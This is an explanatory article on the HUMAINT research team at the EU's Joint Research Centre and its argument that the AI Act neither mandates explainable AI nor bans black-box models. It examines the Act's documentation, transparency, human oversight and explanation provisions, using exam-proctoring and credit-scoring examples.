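# HUMAINT research on explainable AI and the requirements of the EU AI Act

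## HUMAINT, black-box models and what the AI Act asks of them

HUMAINT, short for human behaviour and machine intelligence, is a research team at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. It studies how AI systems affect people, and how people can understand and supervise them. Its work contributes to European AI policy, especially the AI Act, an EU regulation that bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for a longer list it classes as high-risk.

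Many high-risk systems run on models whose workings nobody can follow by inspecting them. Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of techniques meant to make such a system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Readers of the AI Act disagree about whether it obliges anyone to use these techniques. In June 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, Cecilia Panigutti and ten colleagues at the Commission, several of them from HUMAINT, argued that it neither required explainable AI nor prohibited opaque models. Others have read the Act as imposing a stronger duty to explain.

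### The HUMAINT team

HUMAINT began as a three-year project on how machine learning affects human behaviour and the welfare of society. It was part of the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, a unit for emerging problems that involve both science and policy. The project was based at the JRC's site in Seville, according to *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*, a notice from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, where Gómez did research.

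HUMAINT's launch workshop took place on 5 and 6 March 2018. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, the project drew on cognitive science, machine learning, human-computer interaction and economics, and the workshop was to draft a research roadmap. The roadmap was to cover how algorithms might affect people's thinking and decisions, and what evaluation and regulation they would need, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. A participating British research project on algorithmic bias reported on the event under the title *European Commission initiatives to explore regulatory requirements for AI* (UnBias, 2018).

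After its three years, the project became a permanent part of the JRC. Knowledge4Policy's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, the Commission's page on the team, lists its current tasks as research on human and machine intelligence, studies of the social and ethical effects of algorithms, methods for trustworthy AI, and scientific contributions to EU policy. The team examines systems including recommender systems, facial processing, conversational systems and automated driving. It also works with AI Watch, a Commission service that follows the development of AI, on ways to measure bias, ensure transparency and put human oversight into practice. HUMAINT supplies evidence and methods, but the courts, and finally the Court of Justice of the European Union, decide what the law means.

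### Opaque models and ways of explaining them

A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of past examples. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bank's loan model in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. The applicant is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The model calculates a score from these facts. The bank grants the loan if the score reaches a threshold, and her score is below it.

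A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether an account balance is above a certain amount or the applicant is over a certain age, and each path through the questions ends in a decision. If the tree is short, anyone can see why it reached a decision. Günther and colleagues trained one on German credit records and could describe in a sentence how it treats one group of similar applicants: those under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, do not get the loan. A model simple enough to read directly is called an interpretable model.

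Other models are hard to read this way. A random forest combines the answers of many trees, often hundreds, each grown on a different sample of the data. A large neural network passes the input through many layers of arithmetic, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An engineer who has the files can see every number and repeat the calculation, but the effect of each number depends on a great many others, so inspection does not show which facts about the applicant led to the decision. Such a model is called a black box. Secrecy is a different problem. A bank may keep a simple tree confidential, and publishing the tree would solve that, but publishing a neural network's numbers would not help most readers understand its decisions.

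For a black box the usual recourse is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. The best-known methods give quite different things:

- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the model scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results. Its output is a short list of features with weights, showing for instance that the low balance counted heavily against the applicant.
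- SHAP gives each feature of the input a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average one. If the average score is 0.70 and the applicant's is 0.40, SHAP might assign −0.28 to her balance, −0.07 to her income and +0.05 to her age.
- A saliency map is a heat map over an image, brightest where the pixels had most influence on the output. On a chest X-ray it might light up one corner of a lung.
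- A counterfactual explanation is a nearby case with a different result. In the example from Günther and colleagues, the bank tells the applicant that a balance of $14,000 would have got her the loan.

These are local explanations, since each concerns one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. An analyst can build one by averaging the size of the SHAP numbers over thousands of applicants, which ranks the features by their overall influence, or by fitting a small tree that imitates the black box. An inspector deciding whether a system should be on sale mostly needs a global explanation, while a loan officer reviewing one refusal needs a local one. A short decision tree used as the model itself provides both, since the officer can follow a single path and the inspector can read the whole tree. It also shows exactly how the model decides, whereas a post-hoc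 explanation is a separate, simpler account of the model and can be wrong.

### The duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's detailed requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses; the National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, so AI in a medical device can qualify too. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, who develops it or has it developed and places it on the market, from its deployer, who uses it under their own authority in a professional capacity. (The 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user".) If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the loan applicant is neither.

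Opacity was one of the lawmakers' reasons for these rules. *Recital 72*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, presents transparency as the answer to concerns about the "opacity and complexity of certain AI systems". Recitals give the reasons for a law but are not binding by themselves, and the binding duties are in the articles. *Article 16*, in the same edition, makes the provider responsible for meeting the technical requirements. These include those in Articles 11, 13 and 14, described here as amended in July 2026.

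*Article 11* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain products before sale, enough information to judge whether the system complies. *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents, which include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, the relevance of its different parameters, the origin of the training data, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also assess what technical measures deployers will need to interpret the outputs. Nearly all of this describes the system as a whole, and no item in the annex requires an explanation of how the system arrived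 at a particular output.

The transparency duty runs from provider to deployer. *Article 13*, again in the European Commission's text, requires a design "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The next sentence of Article 13(1) makes this a matter of degree: the type and amount of transparency must be appropriate, with a view to letting provider and deployer meet their other obligations. The provider must also supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. Article 13(3) lists what goes into them:

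- who the provider is, and what the system is for;
- how accurate and robust it proved in testing, and what could make it less so;
- foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data;
- changes that the provider has planned in advance;
- the human oversight measures;
- the computing resources, maintenance and logging that the system needs.

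The same list has clauses on explaining and interpreting outputs, and the case for a duty to explain draws on them.

Article 14 concerns the people who watch over the system while it runs. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, and the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The European Commission's *Article 14* then sets out, in paragraph 4, what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

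- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available";
- (d) decide in any given situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
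- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

Point (c) comes closest to mentioning explainable AI. LIME and SHAP are interpretation tools, but the clause mentions such tools only as an example of what to take into account, and the word "available" leaves open whether a provider must create one where none exists. Points (d) and (e) require control over the system. An overseer could in principle exercise that control without knowing why the system produced its output, though she would have less information for deciding when to do so.

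*Article 26* in the Future of Life Institute's edition requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use the system according to the provider's instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Articles 11, 13 and 14 give the loan applicant no direct rights. Where she has a right to an explanation, it comes from Article 86.

Checking that documentation exists is much easier than checking that an overseer understands a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. This costs little but doesn't show whether the oversight works. In the second, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers count how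 many faulty outputs they catch and correctly override. This would provide real evidence, but it would require considerable money and expertise, and the result might not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues warn that almost any arrangement could pass as compliant until there are concrete standards.

### The timetable

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The final version, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies in stages. Under the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first prohibitions apply from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were to follow on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in Annex I products.

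The European Parliament and Council postponed both dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have applied. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to the preamble, the reasons were the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. The standards matter because a provider who follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to conform with the law. Without one, the provider has to work out alone what "sufficiently transparent" means and describe the chosen solution in the technical documentation.

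The amendment barely changed the content of the duties, but it did change which systems they apply to. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending regulation, contains no change to Article 13 or Article 14. Under Article 11, small firms could already submit the documentation in simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps". Machinery moved out of the full high-risk regime, and the Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules instead. For other Annex I products, the Commission can limit particular requirements, including those in Articles 11, 13 and 14, where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers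 and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

As of December 2026, no provider has had to meet these duties and no authority has had occasion to enforce them, so readers have only the Act's wording to go on. Whether a provider can meet the duties with a black-box model depends largely on what "interpret" means. Suppose the credit model gives an applicant a score of 0.40, and the provider's tests show that about 40 per cent of applicants with that score repay their loans. A loan officer who knows this, and who knows for which groups the score is less accurate, understands what the score means and how far to trust it, but not why this applicant received it. If Articles 13 and 14 require only that she understand what the score means, thorough testing and good documentation may be enough. If she must also be able to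 find out why the applicant received it, the provider needs an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation sound enough to rely on.

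## HUMAINT's reading: neither a duty to use explainable AI nor a ban on black boxes

Panigutti and ten colleagues interpreted the proposal in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Nine of the eleven authors worked for the JRC in Ispra and Seville, including Emilia Gómez, who had led the HUMAINT project, and Isabelle Hupont, who also studied how providers could document high-risk systems. The other two, Salvatore Scalzo and Gabriele Mazzini, were Commission officials. Mazzini had led the drafting of the 2021 proposal, so the paper gives some insight into what the drafters intended. But it is not an official Commission interpretation, and the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating changes to the proposal when the paper came out.

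### The argument about the 2021 proposal

Panigutti and colleagues concluded that the proposal neither banned black-box models nor made XAI compulsory. The proposal had started a debate in which some people argued that providers would have to replace black boxes with transparent models, and others that XAI techniques might help providers comply. The researchers pointed out that XAI was still the subject of intense research and had technical limitations. In their view, the proposal relied on transparency, including documentation, and on human oversight to achieve its aims. This leaves providers free to use LIME or SHAP where these techniques help them meet their transparency and oversight duties.

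The proposal's wording gives good support to the claim that it did not ban black boxes. Articles 13 and 14 read much as they do now, and they ruled out no class of model. In Recital 47, the drafters acknowledged that some AI systems may be "incomprehensible to or too complex for natural persons", and they called for "a certain degree of transparency", with documentation and instructions for use. They would have had little reason to prescribe instructions for systems they meant to keep off the market.

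*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) had read the same recital in a similar way more than a year before Panigutti and colleagues. It did not interpret "a certain degree" of transparency as a duty to make a system's processing of data entirely traceable, and it concluded that the draft arguably contained no explainability obligation, even for high-risk systems.

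Article 14(4)(c) makes it harder to show that the proposal did not require XAI. The 2021 version, quoted in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), required that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account "in particular" the system's characteristics and the available "interpretation tools and methods". *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) takes those tools and methods to be explainable AI and reads the clause as requiring it. But the clause required a correct interpretation, and the tools were one thing to consider in reaching it. The 2024 Act weakened the reference to tools by replacing "in particular" with "for example", and it dropped the system's characteristics. A provider who interprets outputs by other means therefore has a somewhat better argument now than in 2021.

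The proposal's explicit transparency duties also concerned the system as a whole. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* agrees with HUMAINT that providers would meet those duties with technical documentation and user instructions, and that the proposal did not explicitly mention local explanations. It disagrees about oversight, which it says may indirectly require local explanations.

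The Act's general design suggests how documentation and oversight might achieve the law's aims even if nobody can say why a model produced a given output. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026), written by a legal officer in the Commission's AI Office, describes a "product safety approach" to protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Under product safety law, a manufacturer typically tests the product, records the design and the results, and warns users about the remaining dangers. A provider can do all of this with a black box, since counting a model's errors does not require knowing their cause. But a test only finds faults in the kinds of cases the tester thought to include.

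### Exam proctoring as a test case

Panigutti and colleagues illustrated their conclusions with AI-based proctoring, the automated supervision of students taking exams online. Universities adopted such systems during the COVID-19 pandemic, and *From data subjects to data suspects*, a law article critical of the practice, suggests that universities may keep using them.

Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024), in *AI Cards*, developed the example in more detail. Panigutti was one of the authors, and they modelled their illustrative system, Proctify, partly on the 2023 case. Proctify works in several steps:

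- A webcam records the student's face throughout the exam. The student has consented to the recording and knows that nobody else may be in the room.
- Software works out the position of the head, the direction of the gaze and the location of points on the face, and displays them on a screen.
- A model that the provider trained on its own dataset uses these measurements to decide whether the student's behaviour is suspicious. Looking away from the screen, leaving the room or having another person present can all count.
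- If the model classes the behaviour as suspicious, an alarm appears and a human instructor decides what to do, such as contacting the student.

A false alarm can lead to an accusation of cheating. In the example, the provider's risk assessment finds that Proctify may be less accurate for students with darker skin and may raise more false alarms for those who wear glasses. It also raises more false alarms and misses more cases when an illness or disability affects how a student's face moves. Instructors may trust the alarms too much. Golpayegani and colleagues list possible harm to students' mental health, future careers, dignity and right not to suffer discrimination.

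The provider can discover the uneven error rates without explaining any of the alarms. It needs to compare error rates between groups, using recordings of many different students and a reliable record of what each was doing. The measures it then takes are also ordinary: representative training data, frequent accuracy tests, expert human proctors and a clear protocol for responding to an alarm.

All this belongs in the technical documentation. For Proctify, the provider would have to describe how the facial analysis feeds the model, where the training videos came from, who labelled them and what counted as suspicious. Golpayegani and colleagues foresee three difficulties. If the provider buys the facial analysis software from another firm, it needs information that the firm may regard as confidential. Some risks will only appear once a university starts using the system, after the provider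 has written the documentation. And the provider must update the documentation after a "substantial modification", but it is unclear which changes are substantial.

The instructor has to interpret alarms during the exam. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students cheat. The system catches 16 of them but also raises an alarm for 49 of the 980 honest students (5 per cent), so about three quarters of the 65 students with an alarm are innocent. An instructor who knows these figures will treat an alarm as a reason to look at the video, while one who knows only that the system catches 80 per cent of cheats may well treat it as proof. The instructions for use can provide the figures, but they must come from conditions like those of the actual exam, because the share of alarms that are false rises if fewer students cheat.

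She must also be free to dismiss the alarm. *Responsible use of AI with Proctor*, the proctoring company Constructor's guidance for its clients, tells institutions to review the flags before they impose any sanction and to give students a way to appeal. The company describes its product's output as preparatory signals and evidence, and leaves the decision to people. This matches the oversight HUMAINT's reading expects, although the guidance doesn't show that universities follow it.

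XAI could still help. A local explanation might show that an alarm came mostly from the direction of the student's gaze during a particular half-minute, so the instructor would know which part of the recording to watch. A global explanation might show the provider that the model reacts to the frames of glasses, which could help it fix a fault that testing had found but not explained. The display of head position and gaze does neither by itself, because it shows the model's inputs but not how the model used them. The provider could also replace the final model with a short decision tree, because the inputs are measurements that people can understand. On HUMAINT's reading, the provider may choose among these designs.

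Proctoring is a favourable example for that reading because the instructor can check the alarm against the video. She can see that a student looked away to think, or that the third person in the room was a child who came in by mistake. A loan officer cannot yet check whether an applicant will repay, so she has less evidence to compare with a low score, and an explanation of the score would be more useful to her. The proctoring example shows that people can oversee some black boxes effectively without XAI, but not that they can do so in all high-risk uses.

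### What the final Act changed for proctoring

The 2021 proposal classed systems for assessing students as high-risk but did not mention exam supervision. Point 3 of Annex III of the 2024 Act also includes systems intended for monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests, which is exactly what Proctify does. It is less clear whether other exam software is high-risk. In 2026 the Commission consulted on draft guidance about classifying high-risk systems. In *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, the e-Assessment Association urged the Commission to distinguish between uses, pointing out that AI can also help design an assessment or draft its questions.

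Article 5(1)(f) of the final law also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The proposal had only required that people be told when such a system was in use. The ban has applied since February 2025, well before the high-risk duties. It covers a proctoring system that infers from a student's face that the student is anxious, because preventing cheating is neither a medical nor a safety reason. A system that only reports that the student turned away from the screen is not covered, because it does not infer an emotion. Documentation, oversight or an explanation of how the model reached its output cannot make a banned feature lawful.

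The 2024 Act gave universities that use proctoring duties of their own. Under Article 26, deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. A public university would have to consider which students the system will affect, how it could harm them and who will oversee it. These duties directly concern students, whereas Articles 11, 13 and 14 mainly govern dealings between the provider, the authorities and the university.

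### Building the documentation

HUMAINT's reading relies heavily on documentation, and in 2023 it was not obvious that the existing formats would be adequate. AI developers already had several, including Model Cards, which are short information sheets about trained models, and Datasheets for Datasets, which do the same for training data. These formats were designed as good practice, not to meet the requirements of the AI Act.

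Hupont, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Documenting high-risk AI*, checked how well such formats fitted the proposal. They listed 20 items of information about AI systems and their datasets that the proposal required, either in the technical documentation or in the information for users. They then compared six widely used approaches against this list and considered whether these could serve as a basis for technical standards. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, AI Factsheets had the best overall coverage, followed by Model Cards and a classification framework from the OECD. The formats designed for data described data well but left out technical information about the system. A later comparison of 36 documentation practices found a similar gap, as few described a whole AI system and the setting in which people use it.

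The setting matters because the Act regulates uses. The same facial analysis software could supervise an exam, where it is high-risk, or place a comic hat on someone's head in a video call. Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2024), in *Use case cards*, designed a form for recording this information. It has two parts:

- a template that describes the system's intended purpose and the people involved, so that a reader can judge its level of risk under the Act;
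- a diagram of how the users and the system interact, in the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation that software engineers use for planning programs.

Golpayegani and colleagues developed the form with EU policy experts and scientists, then asked 11 experts who knew the Act to assess it. Because this group was small and well informed, its approval is weak evidence that an ordinary software company could fill in a card correctly. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the form does not cover technical information or the details of risk management. A card can show that Proctify is high-risk, but not how often Proctify makes mistakes.

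AI Cards, which are one-page summaries with nine sections, fill part of this gap. Golpayegani and colleagues, from the JRC and two Dublin universities, based them on the proposal's list of technical documentation and its rules on risk management. For the risk management part, they also used two international standards, although the JRC had found these insufficient for complying with the Act. The card below shows what a shortened version for Proctify might look like. Its entries on quality, planned changes and certification are hypothetical examples.

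| Section | Entry for Proctify |
|---|---|
| General information | Exam supervision software; version, provider and developer; machine learning applied to facial video |
| Intended use | Education; detects suspicious behaviour in online exams by analysing faces; a university uses it on students sitting an exam |
| Key components | Facial analysis software, behaviour model and training dataset, each with its version and a link to its own documentation |
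| Data processing | Personal data, namely webcam video of students' faces; states whether there is a data protection impact assessment |
| Human involvement | Students know about the system and consent to the recording; instructors receive the alarms and decide what to do; anyone else in the room is an unintended subject |
| Risk profile | Uneven accuracy by skin tone, glasses, illness and disability; automation bias; countered by diverse data, frequent tests, expert proctors and an alarm protocol |
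| Quality | Test scores for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Planned changes | Yearly retraining on new recordings, with the expected effect on error rates |
| Regulations and certification | AI Act and the EU's data protection law; any standards or codes of conduct that the provider follows |

No section of the card calls for the reasons behind a particular alarm. The section on human involvement records whether people can opt in to an output, opt out of it, challenge it, correct it or reverse it, or whether they have no way to avoid it. A provider that had built in an XAI tool could mention it among the transparency measures in the risk profile. XAI is one possible safeguard among several on the card, which closely matches the 2023 reading.

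Each card also has a machine-readable version, which uses a fixed vocabulary for AI systems and their risks so that software can recognise the same kind of risk in documents from different companies. An authority could then search a large collection for cards that list no measure against discrimination, and a provider could update one entry when a safeguard stops working.

Golpayegani and colleagues tested the card format in a survey of 23 master's students in data protection and AI law at Dublin City University, about 30 per cent of whom held notable positions in public bodies, companies or non-governmental organisations. The cards scored an average of 66.3 out of 100 on a standard ease-of-use questionnaire, slightly below the 68 that researchers commonly treat as average. The students mostly found the cards easy to use, with a mean rating of 3.96 out of 5, but leaned towards thinking that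 people would need technical help with them (3.35). Four of the 23 saw no value in the cards for communicating with the public.

Students wanted the card to state the system's limitations and list the tests, their dates and the remaining faults, all of which an overseer would need. Under Article 14, overseers should understand a system's limitations, so a university could not rely on the card alone to prepare its instructors. Participants did not supervise a system with a card, so the survey measured their opinions of the format, not whether it improved their decisions.

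The designers never meant the card to replace the full technical documentation. It leaves out the provider's internal processes, detailed descriptions of models and datasets, and anything specific to one sector. It also has no official status. Golpayegani and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Commission's draft request for European standards did not include any on documenting data, models or AI systems. Spain's AI supervisory agency has since published AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline*, which gives providers practical recommendations. The guideline is not binding either, and the agency offers it as a stopgap until harmonised standards are available.

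## Readings that find a duty to explain in the Act

### Replacing black boxes with interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if they can avoid it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and a person looking at one case cannot tell whether it is one of them.

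Rudin argued that interpretable models are often nearly as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a credit history or a criminal record. She was answering the usual defence of black boxes, which is that they are more accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin suggested a law against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

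The AI Act contains neither rule. The technical documentation covers the main design choices, so an authority could ask why a provider chose a neural network over a short decision tree. But the Act does not require the provider to use the simpler model if the answer is unconvincing.

Article 14(4)(a) of the 2021 proposal gave Rudin's position some support by requiring that overseers be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Balint Gyevnar, Nick Ferguson and Burkhard Schafer considered this surely impossible for black-box models. Taken literally, the requirement would have kept such models off the market, although Recital 47 shows that the drafters expected them to be on it. The 2024 Act requires only that overseers "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations, which is possible with a well-tested black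 box.

A duty to explain has better legal support outside the Act. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas discuss two judgments of the Court of Justice on software that looks for terrorism risks. In the later one, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court ruled out machine learning for screening airline passengers. Officials who cannot tell why the software flagged a passenger cannot do their job of catching false alarms, and the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court. Maxwell and Dumas conclude that people have a fundamental right to explanations of individual outputs wherever a decision seriously affects their rights.

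That goes further than the judgment. The Court was interpreting a directive that requires "pre-determined" criteria, and it objected to self-learning systems that can change their criteria without human review. A credit model that no longer changes after training is not such a system. However, the Court's concern about opacity applies to any black box and could come up again in a case about the AI Act.

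One answer to Rudin, implied by HUMAINT's reasoning, is that the Act controls the risks of opaque models through testing, documentation and oversight, and leaves the choice of model to the provider. This describes the law correctly, but Rudin's argument is about what providers ought to build, and it remains strong for credit scoring, where the data are mostly the kind she had in mind.

### Whether interpreting an output requires an explanation

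A more common objection to HUMAINT's reading is that the Act allows black boxes but requires somebody to explain their outputs. It rests on Article 14(4)(c), under which overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) connected this clause of the proposal with the next one, on disregarding, overriding or reversing the output. On this reading, overseers interpret an output to decide whether to follow it, so the interpretation must be good enough for that decision.

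Gyevnar and colleagues built on this analysis. They regarded the instructions for use as an explanation that the provider gives before the system runs, and thought that Article 14(4) seemed to require a further explanation after each decision. Maxwell and Dumas saw only a possible indirect requirement. They reasoned that understanding a particular output generally takes more than a description of the whole system, and expected many providers to discover that they needed local explanations when they assessed their system's risks.

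Their example is a bank officer whose software has flagged a customer for possible money laundering. Before she reports the customer to the police, she needs to know what was suspicious. She cannot work out from the software's general error rate which of several hundred transactions to look at. It is not clear that the 2024 Act classes such software as high-risk, but officials who use high-risk systems can face the same difficulty.

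HUMAINT stated that the proposal's transparency and oversight rules did not make XAI compulsory. A reader can reach the opposite conclusion only by assuming both that interpreting an output means knowing why the system produced it and that only an XAI method can supply the reason.

The first step holds for only some outputs. A doctor who knows a blood test's normal range and how often the test is wrong can interpret the result correctly without knowing any of the chemistry. A tested credit score is similar. A proctoring alarm comes with a video that the instructor can watch. The money-laundering flag is harder to interpret without a stated reason, because it gives the officer little to check.

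The second step fails whenever the model is interpretable. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a simple formula that predicts a country's population from past figures. A reasonably skilled user needs no separate explanation to see how the data lead to the forecast. The officer might also find the reason herself by going through the account, if she has time.

Article 14(4)(c) therefore requires an explanation of individual outputs only where overseers have no other adequate way to judge them. HUMAINT's conclusion is correct as a general statement about the Act, but a provider cannot infer from it that its own system needs no explanations. The provider has to examine what the overseers will see, how much time they will have and what else they can check.

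### What the final text added

Panigutti and her colleagues wrote about the proposal. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council added several provisions on explanation and relaxed one existing requirement.

| Subject | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What overseers must understand, Article 14(4)(a) | "Fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | "Properly understand" the relevant ones |
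| Explaining outputs, Article 13(3)(b)(iv) | No such item | Instructions for use describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output |
| Interpreting outputs, Article 13(3)(b)(vii) | No such item, though the instructions had to cover technical measures that help users interpret outputs | Instructions also contain, "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
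| Explanation for the person affected | No such right | Article 86 |

Point (iv) is the best evidence in Article 13 for a duty to explain. It refers to explaining an output, not just interpreting it, and the lawmakers seem to have expected that some high-risk systems could help with this. The argument depends on the meaning of "where applicable". The phrase could mean that a provider must describe a feature that helps explain outputs if the system has one, or that the system must have one wherever an explanation would be useful.

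The first meaning fits the text better. Point (iv) is in a list of what the instructions contain, and a requirement to build a feature would fit more naturally in Article 13(1), which deals with design. Point (vii) is broader, since error rates or worked examples can also help a deployer interpret an output. HUMAINT's reasoning implies that both points add to the documentation without requiring a particular technique. They may still affect sales, because a bank comparing two credit-scoring systems can see from the instructions which one offers explanations.

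Article 86 is a bigger change, because it gives a right to the person whom the decision affects. Under Article 86(1) of the EU AI Act, that person can demand an explanation from the deployer if all of these conditions hold:

- the deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output;
- the system is high-risk and listed in Annex III, but not under point 2, which covers critical infrastructure;
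- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers that this has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can make exceptions. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It does not cover systems that are high-risk solely because they are part of an Annex I product, such as a medical device.

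The explanation concerns the deployer's decision, which may differ from the system's output. Suppose a loan officer looks at a low credit score, checks the applicant's bank statements and refuses the loan because she has missed several rent payments. The bank can explain this without knowing how the model works. If the bank instead automatically refuses everyone below a certain score, it can tell the applicant that her score was too low, but it is doubtful whether that explanation is meaningful unless it includes the reason for the low score.

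Lawmakers can require more detailed explanations than Article 86 does. Maxwell and Dumas describe a French law on decisions by public authorities under which people can obtain the algorithm's parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to their own case.

A ruling on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, suggests what "meaningful" might require. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation. The Court said that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce a basic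 one by running the model again with a different income or account balance.

The 2023 thesis still holds in a narrow form after Article 86. The 2024 Act still doesn't prohibit black boxes or require any particular XAI technique, and HUMAINT's reasoning implies that a deployer may explain a decision from its own records and its employees' reasons. But the Act no longer addresses opacity through documentation and oversight alone. A deployer whose decisions simply follow a black box's output will probably need some way to explain that output, whether or not it is called XAI.

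### Explainable AI as a means of compliance

Some researchers leave the question of a legal duty aside and consider how XAI could help with compliance. Hummel, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act, Stakeholder Needs, and Explainable AI*, examined a system that supports clinical decisions in intensive care. Their case study considered both the needs of the system's users, where XAI research usually starts, and the duties the Act assigns to its provider and deployer. In a version revised in March 2026, they concluded that XAI helps with compliance but is not sufficient for it, and noted that the Act does not name a technical method. HUMAINT's reasoning leads to the same result. If such a system is high-risk only as a medical device, Article 86 gives the patient no right to an explanation, and the case for XAI depends on what the doctors and nurses need.

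In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight experts about explainability under the Act. The experts thought that a suitable explanation depends on the setting and the audience. They complained of vague rules and technical trade-offs, and wanted field-specific rules, explanations designed around users, and combinations of methods. The interviews suggest that specialists find it hard to tell what would count as compliance, though eight interviews cannot settle what the law means.

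In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to make the choice of explanation method more systematic. They selected ten methods that appear often in surveys of the field and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether an explanation leaves out features that mattered and whether it stays much the same when the input barely changes. ChatGPT suggested initial ratings, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature.

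A legal expert on the team identified the properties each provision calls for. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The researchers averaged the weighted ratings within each of up to three groups (faithfulness to the model, robustness and complexity), then averaged the groups. They also excluded methods that give the wrong kind of explanation for a provision. For example, LIME explains single outputs, so it cannot count towards the Article 11 documentation, which describes the whole system.

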